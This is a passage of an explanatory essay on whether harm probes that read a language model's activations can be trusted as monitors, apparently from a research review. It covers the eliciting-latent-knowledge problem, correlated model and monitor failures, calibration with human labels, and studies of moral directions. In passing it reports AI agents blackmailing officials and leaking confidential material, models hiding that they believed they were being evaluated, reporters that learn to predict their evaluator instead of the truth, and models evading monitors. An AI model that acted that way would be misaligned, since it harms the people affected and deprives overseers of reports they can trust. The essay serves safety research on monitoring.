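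These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues drop a method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, because they want methods that would still work for systems much more capable than people. ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations may or may not come up in practice. The vault example shows that we can't infer how a reporter will behave on hard cases from its accuracy on easy ones, but it gives no reason to think that most reporters become human simulators.

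Whether a diamond is on its pedestal doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but whether a joke is demeaning, like some other kinds of harm, does depend on people's judgement. To detect harms of that kind, a monitor needs a readout of human judgement. The danger is that people's judgement based on what they can see may differ from the judgement they would make with all the model's information. For example, a probe that responds to "a reviewer would object to this" would give a low score to a code change with a well-hidden back door, while a probe that responds to "this will let an intruder in" would give it a high one. If the training examples contain only obvious back doors, the two probes are equally accurate on them.

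Even a simple probe, such as a difference of means, may have this problem. The probe cannot simulate anybody itself, but a language model is pretrained to predict what people will write, so its activations may already contain an estimate of how people would react. A single direction might be enough to read that estimate.

### A theorem about honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which link the facts of a situation, an agent's decisions and its reward with arrows showing what affects or informs what. In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements but is *latent* for the developers, meaning they have no record of it. The diagram therefore has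 no arrow from sunshine to the reward, and the developers cannot directly reward correct answers about it.

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives what the agent itself considers most likely. More exactly, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

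where $\Pr_A$ is probability according to the agent's own model of the world and $o$ is everything it observes when it answers. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each, "sunshine" is the honest answer even on a day that turns out to be foggy.

Developers usually cannot see an agent's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly. Friedl and colleagues show that rewarding correct answers can encourage it indirectly. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review later confirms. The referee does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right, so the reward encourages honest calls, even though a few will be wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, an agent is truthful exactly when it is honest, if it is capable enough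 and its observations are enough to determine the answer.

The result depends on good feedback. Occasional random mistakes by the developers may leave the incentive intact, but mistakes that follow a pattern are more serious because an agent can learn the pattern. Friedl and colleagues prove that in that case every *robustly capable* agent, meaning one that earns the highest possible reward however conditions change, will give the answers its evaluator would accept.

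The impossibility theorem covers an easier case, in which the feedback is perfect throughout training. Suppose a company trains a model to say whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who labels every training example correctly but would miss some subtle bugs elsewhere. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say whether the engineer would call it correct" are different goals, but they have the same best answers on all the training examples. An agent that always predicts the engineer's opinion would therefore get a perfect score. A training method that doesn't distinguish between agents with perfect scores may produce this one, so no such method is guaranteed to produce an honest agent.

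This proof depends mainly on the condition about indifference. Real training is not indifferent, since neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, and nobody has shown whether such tendencies favour honesty. The theorem also does not estimate how often training would go wrong, and it applies to methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour, whereas probes use its internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest future research on feedback based on interpretability. Still, an engineer who fits a probe to labelled examples faces a similar ambiguity, because many readouts can fit the same labels.

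One experiment suggests that a change in training can make a model less inclined to copy its evaluator's faults. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check a user's answers to one-digit additions. The reward was sometimes higher for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting it. In some runs, each prompt included a number indicating how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers set this number to zero, lower than any value the model had seen. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the number.

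Three of the nine labelled runs kept the original model's habit of agreeing with users. The method also requires people to describe how their feedback goes wrong, so it helps less with mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This favours the developers, because an agent with no variable for sunshine could have no best guess about it, and the definition of an honest answer would no longer apply.

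### Concepts that do not translate

A system's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to divide up the world. Alignment researchers sometimes illustrate a mismatch between ontologies with an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and wants to know whether animals have souls. Someone who does not believe in souls could still answer "yes" to convey that animals suffer. That answer might help the altruist decide about meat, but it would mislead them about what happens to animals after death.

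The person who fits a harm probe may be in the altruist's position. A model's concept of harm may be close to the human one but much coarser, because training refines a concept only as far as the training task requires. For example, a model may have learned to distinguish requests for poison from requests for recipes without learning to distinguish a safe laboratory procedure from a slightly altered, dangerous one. A probe would still score both procedures, but training it on more labels could not recover a distinction that the model does not make. Developers could train the model to make that distinction if they could specify it correctly themselves.

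A worse possibility is that the model has no usable counterpart to the concept. Christiano and colleagues describe an easy case, in which a person thinks about where the diamond is and the model records what is at each point in space. A short search through the points translates between the two. The translation might be much longer if the model worked with atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise parts of the model's computation as concepts.

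Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis supports the opposite view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) writes that if the hypothesis is false, interpretability would offer at best weak correlations that do not generalise well. A harm probe could then do very well on a test set and be nearly useless on anything new. Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and that this explains most of their disagreement, and gives roughly a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right on this point.

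Yudkowsky replied with a narrower claim. He would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of electrons inside an AI system. He expects concepts about actions to differ more from human ones, and *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, to differ most. "Easy to understand" is reflective because it depends on who is trying to understand. He considers human values heavily reflective too. He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI system in any direction its builders choose.

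Like Wentworth's theory, this account gives more reason to expect a shared concept of injury than one of wrongdoing. If it is right, a probe should be better at detecting physical danger than manipulation or cruelty, which researchers can test.

The usual reply is that a language model has to learn human concepts to predict human writing, including concepts such as the soul that may match nothing in the world. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argued that any system that predicts people efficiently will probably represent what they want, and also what they say they want when the two differ. In the same way, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes on it.

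For current language models, this is a strong reply to the claim that human concepts have no translation. But it makes the problem of the guarded diamond worse, because a model that can predict how people would judge an act has what a human simulator needs. The maths example also weakens the reply, because a model that predicts students' mistakes represents both the wrong answers and the right one, and a probe fitted to the students' own answer sheets might read either. A probe can therefore find a human concept of harm that covers only the harm people would notice.

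### Where the failures should appear

Taken literally, this view is almost impossible to refute, because no number of successes can prove that a monitor will never fail. It becomes testable if its proponents say where they expect failures. Their arguments suggest failures in cases that people could not have labelled and in cases where training has changed both the model's concept and its behaviour.

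| Question | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the concept match human judgement? | It matches on familiar cases but fails where harm is hard for people to see | A probe fitted to easy cases also ranks hard ones correctly, as experts later establish |
| Is it independent of the model's behaviour? | The monitor and the model tend to fail on the same requests | The monitor detects harmful requests equally well whether the model answers or refuses them |
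| Does it survive fine-tuning? | A frozen probe keeps its accuracy on old tests while missing harms that the new training encouraged | The frozen probe detects those new harms too |
| Does it survive a change of values? | Harm that the model has come to endorse scores as harmless | Endorsed harm still scores as high as it did before |
| Does it survive deception and training pressure? | The signal follows what evaluators would notice, and fades when the model can fool them | The signal stays high during deception that evaluators could not have detected |

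## The view that the concept is an instrument to be calibrated from outside

Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick, without knowing how fuel gauges work. People who hold the third view treat harm probes the same way. They need a probe's scores to agree with verdicts that people reached by other means, and they need to know how often the scores and verdicts disagree. The model's concept of harm doesn't have to be correct, or even be a single concept.

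### Labels as the standard

On the third view, a model's activations are like the mercury in a thermometer, which expands as it warms. A thermometer maker turns this expansion into a scale by marking the mercury's level in melting ice and in boiling water. Examples that people have labelled serve the same purpose as the ice and boiling water. Engineers use activations because training happens to have made them convenient to measure with.

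On the third view, when a probe and a label disagree, the probe is wrong unless people look at the request again and change their own minds. Someone who takes the model's concept as the standard might instead see a low score as a reason to reconsider the label. The third view also makes some puzzles less pressing. Llorente-Saguer's two accurate harm directions, 73° apart in the same layer, are awkward for anyone looking for the model's one concept of harm. But two different instruments can measure the same thing well, as mercury and alcohol thermometers do.

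The thermometer analogy breaks down in one respect. Two marks are enough for a thermometer because mercury expands almost evenly between them, but nobody has a similar law for harm. A probe fitted to 200 prompts has to score millions of others that nobody labelled, and its success depends on how the model represents them. The third view therefore partly shares the first view's reliance on the model's concept. People decide what counts as correct, but they need the concept to generalise from their labels. Proponents of the third view want to test that generalisation for each kind of harm before relying on it.

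The labels need checking as well. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a language model acting as judge produced the labels, and the researchers excluded unlabelled chunks from both training and evaluation. The 93.1% catch rate therefore measures agreement with that judge on the chunks it labelled, and the unlabelled chunks may well have been harder. A strict holder of the third view would want people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts first.

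### The cost of failing together

On this view, circularity is a matter of degree, measured by how often the monitor fails when the model fails. Suppose people have labelled a large set of requests as harmful. The model mishandles a share $p$ of them and the monitor misses a share $q$. The dangerous cases are those where both fail, because the harm gets through without an alarm.

Let $X$ be 1 when the model fails on a request and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be the same for the monitor. The averages of $X$ and $M$ are $p$ and $q$. The product $XM$ is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the share of joint failures. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has variance $p(1-p)$, so the correlation $r$ between the two kinds of failure is

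$$r = \frac{\Pr(\text{both fail}) - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

and rearranging gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the same identity to pairs of safeguards around a language model. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.1, then $pq$ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model mishandles 1,000:

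| Correlation $r$ | Both fail | Misses among the model's 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 90% of harmful requests in every row. In the last row it is useless as a backup, since it catches only requests the model would have handled properly anyway.

A less accurate monitor can therefore give better protection. With $p$ still at 0.1, a monitor that misses 5% of harmful requests at a correlation of 0.5 leaves 3.8% with no defence. One that misses 20% but fails independently of the model leaves only 2%. (This assumes that both raise equally many false alarms.)

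Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that $r$ cannot reach 1 unless the two failure rates are equal. If the model mishandles 10% of requests and the monitor misses 20%, $r$ is at most 0.67, even when the monitor misses everything the model mishandles. The monitor's miss rate on the requests the model mishandles is easier to compare between monitors. The identity also applies only when the model and monitor receive the same input. If one prompt fools the model and another fools the monitor, we still don't know how often a single prompt fools both.

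A positive correlation also doesn't prove that the monitor has inherited the model's faults. Suppose the model and the monitor never fail on half the requests, which are easy, and each fails independently on 20% of the other half. Each then fails on 10% of all requests, but they fail together on 2% instead of 1%, because some requests are harder for both. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, differences in difficulty explained much of the association between safeguards. A company that wants to know how much sharing a network adds to the correlation could compare $r$ with its value for a monitor that never reads the model's activations.

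### Who works this way

Few people defend the third view as a doctrine. It is easier to find in how research teams choose and check their tools.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it worries about *black-box* monitoring, which relies on a model's outputs and written reasoning. A model that can work through intermediate steps in its activations, without having to write them out, may leave no written record of them for a monitor to read.

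*Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable through their written reasoning, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. This kind of monitoring has become less dependable with newer models. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that *white-box* monitoring, which inspects activations directly, has become more urgent.

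That argument supports reading activations but leaves open how far to trust them. Lindsey wants to evaluate white-box techniques as well as deploy them, and earlier work at Anthropic offers an example. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one module to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method is highly circular, because both modules started as copies of the model under study and the training rewarded accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions directly. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers then checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and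 changes to the prompts.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems, and it judges its progress by empirical feedback.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside tester, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". Activations can count as evidence under this definition, but they have no special authority. AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

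In May 2026, AISI published a report on how oversight might deteriorate, based partly on 25 expert interviews. AISI then tracked the properties that make systems monitorable while testing frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitors for AI agents are now commonly language models that read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The findings therefore strengthen the case for another source of evidence, but they don't establish that probes are a good one.

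"Outside" can also mean outside the company. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that AI companies often build monitors from their own internal models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims, such as that its monitors would detect a rogue deployment of an AI agent on its systems.

### Three outside checks

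A company can calibrate a probe against fresh human labels, a separately trained classifier, or an earlier version of the same model.

Fitting a probe can take few fresh labels. On the compliance benchmarks in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a readout of activations fitted to 20 labelled pairs came within 1% of the AUROC it reached with all the training data. Testing a probe takes far more labels. If a probe catches all of 20 harmful requests that the model mishandled, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such requests without a miss. If the model mishandles one harmful request in ten, people would need to label about 3,000 harmful requests to find those 300.

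They would also have to choose those requests without using the probe. According to Goodfire, one recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts, so people can read only a tiny sample. If they read only transcripts that the probe flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses.

A second classifier can help by flagging cases where it disagrees with the first, so that people can examine them. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares four probes with two text monitors, which are language models that classify what a user and a model have written. The text monitors were more accurate, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996 against 0.965 to 0.982 for the probes, but the probes took much less computation to run. Guan and colleagues calibrated each threshold to give 1% false alarms on one set of responses, but on the test set the false-alarm rates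 were 2.5% to 6.8% for the probes and 0.2% and 2.1% for the text monitors.

The same researchers measured something close to the joint failures in the formula. After fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened a model's safety training, jailbreaks succeeded 50% of the time on average. Blocking the responses that a probe flagged reduced this to 4.2%, so the probe missed about one in twelve of the model's failures. This result is encouraging, but the fine-tuning did not particularly push the model to stop representing harm.

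A separate classifier may still share the model's blind spots. Both text monitors in this comparison were Qwen models, as was the model whose responses they judged. Even systems from different companies tend to fail on the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of code that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and combining five of them by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. It also cites research showing that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces the problem, which predates language models, to Knight and Leveson's work on multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ.

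Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself requires no new labels at first. The company that fine-tunes its model on misleading sales conversations could keep the old model, run the same conversations through both versions, and look for those where the harm score has dropped sharply. A drop doesn't establish which version is right, but it helps people choose which conversations to review, and the new training cannot have altered the old model's activations. However, both versions share the same pretraining, so a blind spot from that stage would produce no difference between their scores. The old model also has access only to the text the new one wrote. If the new model plans something without writing it down, the possibility that worries Lindsey, the old model may have nothing to detect.

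### Where the labels run out

The main objection is the problem of the guarded diamond, which is that people can reliably label only what they are able to judge. A company that cannot recognise some harms would underestimate how often its monitor fails. Suppose a model mishandles 1,000 harmful requests, but people recognise only 900 of them as harmful, and the monitor misses 90 of those. The company will report a miss rate of 10%. If the monitor also misses the other 100, the true rate is 19%, and more labelling by the same people would not reveal the difference.

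Holders of the third view accept this limit but argue that people can extend it. An engineer who plants a back door can label it correctly, like the operator who stages a trick in the vault. After an incident, investigators can work out what happened and label activity that looked harmless at the time. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training a separate AI system to turn questions such as "Is it reward hacking on this input?" into criteria that people can test, and then to produce the relevant data. The system would learn from many oversight tasks with verified answers. This is still a research plan, and people would be relying on another learned model, though they could check its answers on those tasks.

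Researchers who calibrate a concept from outside can also limit what they claim for it, just as the maker of a thermometer marked from 0 to 100 degrees doesn't claim that it works in a furnace. The paper on the cyber-misuse probes says that extending them to biological weapons would require training data, policies and evaluations specific to that harm. It leaves open whether the probes would still work on a model that deliberately tries to evade them.

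This is a good answer for ordinary misuse, where experts can usually recognise the harm once they look closely. It is weaker for a model more capable than the people checking it, because engineers can plant only the back doors they can think of, and an investigation can begin only after somebody notices that something went wrong.

### Predictions

People who hold this view expect outside tests to reveal when a probe has gone wrong, and they expect new labels will usually repair it. Without those expectations, a view that recommends testing everything might predict nothing, because its holders could call any failure a reason to recalibrate. The first view would look better if probes stayed accurate through every change without recalibration, and the second would look better if probes failed in ways that no outside test could reveal.

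| Question | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the concept match human judgement? | It matches well for kinds of harm that the labels cover and less well elsewhere, and new labels close much of the gap | New labels make no difference |
| Is it independent of the model's behaviour? | Partly, and engineers can reduce the correlation by changing the training examples or the readout | The correlation stays the same whatever they change |
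| Does it survive fine-tuning? | Scores drift, fresh labels reveal the drift, and refitting corrects it | A probe passes fresh tests and then fails on similar cases in use |
| Does it survive a change of values? | Scores for harm that the model now endorses may fall, but comparison with the earlier version exposes the fall | Scores stay the same in both versions while the new model's actual failures go undetected |
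| Does it survive deception and training pressure? | The signal weakens under some kinds of training, and tests with planted deception show by how much | The probe detects planted deception but misses deception that investigators later uncover |

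## How closely does a model's concept of harm match human judgement?

To find out how closely a model's concept of harm matches the human one, researchers need to test a probe on harder comparisons than a request for a bomb and a request for a cake, which everyone ranks the same way. They also have to use human judgements that they did not use to find the probe's direction, and decide whose judgements count.

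### Moral concepts in the activations

Much of this research draws on *moral foundations theory*, a psychological theory that moral judgement involves several separate concerns. The usual five are care (about harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. Kicking a dog violates care, cheating at cards violates fairness, and betraying one's team violates loyalty. Other psychologists argue that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm. If they are right, a good harm probe would cover most of what people find wrong, whereas on the five-part theory it would cover perhaps a fifth.

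Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns in 14 models. They started from a standard set of one-sentence scenes, such as a man snickering at a cancer patient's bald head. A language model expanded the set to about 200 scenes per concern, and human experts reviewed the additions. About 200 more scenes described breaches of mere convention. For each concern, the researchers took the difference of means between the moral scenes and the convention scenes.

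They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. If the care direction matches what people mean by care, posts labelled as care should score higher than posts without moral content. The labelled posts did score higher for all five concerns in all seven base models, but by small margins. The best model had an average AUROC of 0.66, where chance is 0.5. The median across models was 0.61 for authority and only 0.56 for loyalty.

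Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label and reported each direction at the layer where it separated the posts best. But going from one-sentence scenes to Reddit posts is a demanding test, and some of the loss may come from the change of style. The models seem to have learned something related to human moral categories, but the signal is too weak to use for monitoring.

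Yu and colleagues also used the directions to steer the models during a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the score for that concern rose or fell roughly in proportion to how much of the direction was added. Answers about political ideology shifted too, in line with the link psychologists have found between conservatism and concerns such as loyalty and authority. This is good evidence that the directions causally influence questionnaire answers, but it doesn't establish whether they influence what a model does when carrying out a task.

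Later training made the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B much better at separating posts, but it weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B. How sharply a model distinguishes care therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how six moral concerns relate to one another inside three Olmo models. It used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each concern. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A separate probe for each concern was almost perfectly accurate, though on very small test sets. In the main model, the directions of the six probes had an average cosine of about 0.22 to 0.27, which puts them roughly 75° apart. The average for six non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment, was only 0.013.

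So these models have separate directions for separate moral concerns, and those directions share a component that the directions for ordinary concepts lack. That component could represent moral importance in general. It could also represent emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would distinguish the two.

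Moral psychologists often sort the six concerns into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. Neither study found this grouping in the models. Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test was too weak to rule it out, because six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Yu and colleagues found that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models.

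The mismatch suggests that concepts people consider closely related may not be close together in a model, and that a probe for one may not detect the other. It does not prove that the models differ from people, because societies also differ in how they group these concepts.

### One concept of harm, or many

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted 55 probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. They used ten harmful prompts per kind and a baseline of ten harmless ones. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data. At every layer except one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 probes.

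Taken at face value, this means that the model has a single concept of harm. If all 55 directions have the same length and the same cosine $c$ with one another, the largest component accounts for a share

$$\frac{1 + 54c}{55}$$

of the variation. For that share to reach 95%, $c$ has to be about 0.95. Hate speech and data theft would then be only 18° apart.

The choice of baseline could produce some of this closeness. Seen from Sydney, London and Paris lie in almost the same direction, although they are different cities. In the same way, directions from one set of harmless prompts to many kinds of harm can look alike because they all start in the same place. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effect by comparing six non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences:

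| Directions | Baseline | Average cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | matched sentences for each | 0.013 | 89° |
| Six moral concerns | matched sentences for each | 0.26 | 75° |
| Six non-moral concepts | one shared set | 0.53 | 58° |
| 55 kinds of harm, as the 95% result implies | ten harmless prompts | about 0.95 | 18° |

With only a shared baseline in common, unrelated concepts looked more alike than the moral concerns did. The shared baseline probably doesn't explain a cosine of 0.95, though that figure comes from different models and concepts. The 55 sets of harmful prompts also came from one collection and may share a style.

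Other results from Shah and colleagues are evidence against a single concept of harm. After they removed a probe's direction from the activations, a new probe was still about 87% accurate, so the first direction had not captured everything that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Clusters of the 55 directions matched the human categories no better than chance. On new data, accuracy averaged only 65% across layers, even though the harmless items were school maths problems. The words that scored highest for weapons included relevant ones, such as "terrorism", but also "Halifax" and "the".

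The direction also depends on the layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared directions for self-harm at different depths of four models. Directions from neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but directions from the first and last thirds of a model had similarities of only 0.14 to 0.38. Researchers who refer to "the harm direction" should therefore specify the kind of harm and the layer.

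A direction that appears to measure harm can mostly measure something else. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested a direction that detected malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. The direction also flagged 98% of harmless instructions with the same wording around them. When the researchers kept that wording fixed and varied only the goal, harmful goals still separated well from harmless ones. This suggests that the model did represent harm, but the original direction mainly detected the presence of an inserted instruction.

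### Whose judgement counts

So far "human judgement" has meant a label in a dataset. Many of these labels, like those in XSTest, record what a model should refuse, which depends partly on company policy. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people rate AI-generated images, notes that safety evaluations in industry also consider legal liability. A probe that matches such labels perfectly could therefore reflect concern about legal liability as well as people's sense of harm.

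People also disagree about what is harmful. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a message was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders sometimes missed harm that members saw, and sometimes saw harm that members didn't. The ratings differed significantly, and the gaps between medians were largest for messages about Asian people, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

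Averaging people's judgements can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose a message targets a group, and 80% of the group's members find it harmful but only 30% of outsiders do. On average, four people on a panel of two members and eight outsiders would call it harmful, so a majority vote would usually label it harmless. A probe that gave the message a low harm score would then count as correct, although most of the people the message targets would disagree.

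Identity does not always explain disagreement. In *Just a strange pic*, demographic groups differed in how harmful they found images, but their rating patterns were similar whether or not an image depicted their own identity. Ratings also depend on whether people are asked about harm to themselves or to others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected these two ratings separately, a distinction that is lost in a dataset with a single "harmful" column. In *Just a strange pic*, the gap between the two ratings also varied between groups, possibly because the raters had different "others" in mind.

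More raters per item would at least reveal the disagreement. *SimBench* (2025) describes a dataset in which 173 people from the United States and India judged the safety of the last reply in 990 chatbot conversations. Each question has about 72 responses. If 60% of people consider a reply unsafe, a majority vote of three raters will label it safe about 35% of the time. A probe cannot reliably match a label that depends this much on which three people gave it.

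High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on hard cases. If 900 of 1,000 conversations are clear and 100 are contested, a probe that is right on 98% of the clear ones and half of the contested ones is still 93% accurate.

For some contested cases, the model's activations may not contain a verdict. Reblitz-Richardson also fitted probes to dilemmas that set one moral concern against another, such as care against authority when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The probe direction for each dilemma overlapped slightly with the directions for its two concerns, and in most cases the two contributed about equally. This suggests that the models represented the conflict without resolving it. Anyone who wants a harm score for the nurse's action would have to decide how much weight to give each concern.

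Disagreement between cultures also shows up in the activations. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three models thousands of everyday situations from 75 countries and measured how much the activations changed when the prompt named the country. Naming the United States changed them least in every model, so the activations were already closest to those for the United States when no country was named. They also compared the distances between countries in the activations with distances in the World Values Survey, for the 43 countries it covers. The correlations were 0.28, 0.34 and 0.52, so the models reflected some of the differences between societies but missed many others.

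The situations were about things like when to open a present, which bear on harm only indirectly. But many harms depend on similar conventions, which help determine, for example, whether a remark is an insult. A probe fitted to prompts that don't name a country may well default to American conventions.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements also changed with the language of the prompt and only partly matched the patterns in the corresponding cultures. Care, which people often consider the most widely shared moral concern, did not significantly predict the models' decisions in any of six languages. The study examined the models' answers but not their activations, which may have been more consistent.

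### From harmful requests to harmful conduct

Almost all of this evidence concerns text that the model did not write. A yardstick for a model's own safety also has to measure harm in what the model plans and does.

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by reading its screen, on tasks where the danger became apparent only when an agent combined information from different screens. When researchers added a sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction and left the screens unchanged, general-purpose models carried out the harmful action in 1.1% to 22% of cases. Without that sentence, the rate was 16 to 81 percentage points higher, depending on the model. More reasoning lowered the rate, but in one model only from 92% to 47%.

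The researchers conclude that the agents have the relevant safety knowledge but do not piece it together from the screens. If so, a harm probe might not help, because the model never formed a judgement for it to detect. But the activations may represent the danger even though the agent proceeds, in which case a probe could flag it. We cannot tell from the agents' behaviour alone which explanation is correct.

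A related problem is that good answers on a test of moral judgement don't rule out harmful behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from several developers worked as agents in a fictional company with harmless business goals. Under pressure from conflicting goals, models from every developer sometimes behaved maliciously, for example by blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material.

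Some evidence suggests that harmful conduct has its own readable signals inside a model, such as Goodfire's direction for cheating. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) trained a readout partly on examples of the same action with and without authorisation, and it predicted unauthorised actions with an AUROC of 0.94. However, authorisation is a narrower concept than harm, since an authorised action can still hurt someone.

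A probe for harmful conduct would also have to measure the conduct itself, not the model's self-assessment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. Some of the models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned AI systems. In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment, so a probe fitted to one direction would probably miss the other.

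### What the three views can claim

In Reblitz-Richardson's main model, the moral directions acquired their shared component within the first 5,000 steps of pretraining, long before any training in how to behave. People who consider the concept a sound standard can cite this timing, which they would expect if models pick up moral concepts from human writing. But they also predicted that scores would rank cases the way well-informed people do, even in unfamiliar wording, and an AUROC of 0.66 on Reddit posts is poor by that measure. The models may have a better concept than these simple directions can read, but a monitor that relies on the directions can't use the part they miss.

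People who reject a model's concept of harm as a yardstick predicted that it would match human judgement on familiar cases and fail where harm is hard to see. The studies neither confirm nor refute that it fails on the harder cases, because their labels came from people or language models, and Yu and colleagues deliberately discarded ambiguous posts. A probe could agree with every label and still miss harm that the labellers missed.

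The way the probes failed is the best support for the third view, in which people calibrate the concept from outside. When Reblitz-Richardson applied probes fitted to plain statements to the narrative dilemmas, those for authority and loyalty performed close to chance. Yet their directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs. The scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer worked. In addition to false alarms on harmless prompts that sound alarming, Tsatsos found that a threshold for harm probes did not carry over from one dataset to another. A modest number of new labels can correct a threshold but cannot settle disagreements between the people who supply them, so a company with users in both India and the United States would still have to decide whose ratings to calibrate against.

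## Does the readout measure harm or the model's own decision?

A harm probe may read a judgement of the request or only the model's plan to refuse it, and high accuracy on ordinary test sets doesn't show which. Mishra and colleagues proposed this distinction and designed tests to tell the two apart. They call a score *faithful* if it depends mainly on the judgement. That judgement may still be bad, so they test the score's accuracy separately from its independence of the refusal plan.

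A score that reflects only the model's plan to answer or refuse can detect more harm than its refusals do. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of refusing a request for help with fraud and a 1% chance of refusing to translate a menu, and it happens to answer both. A monitor that reads those chances can flag the fraud request and let the translation through. But if a persuasive excuse lowers the chance of refusing the fraud request to 1%, the monitor can no longer distinguish the two.

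### Where two models disagree

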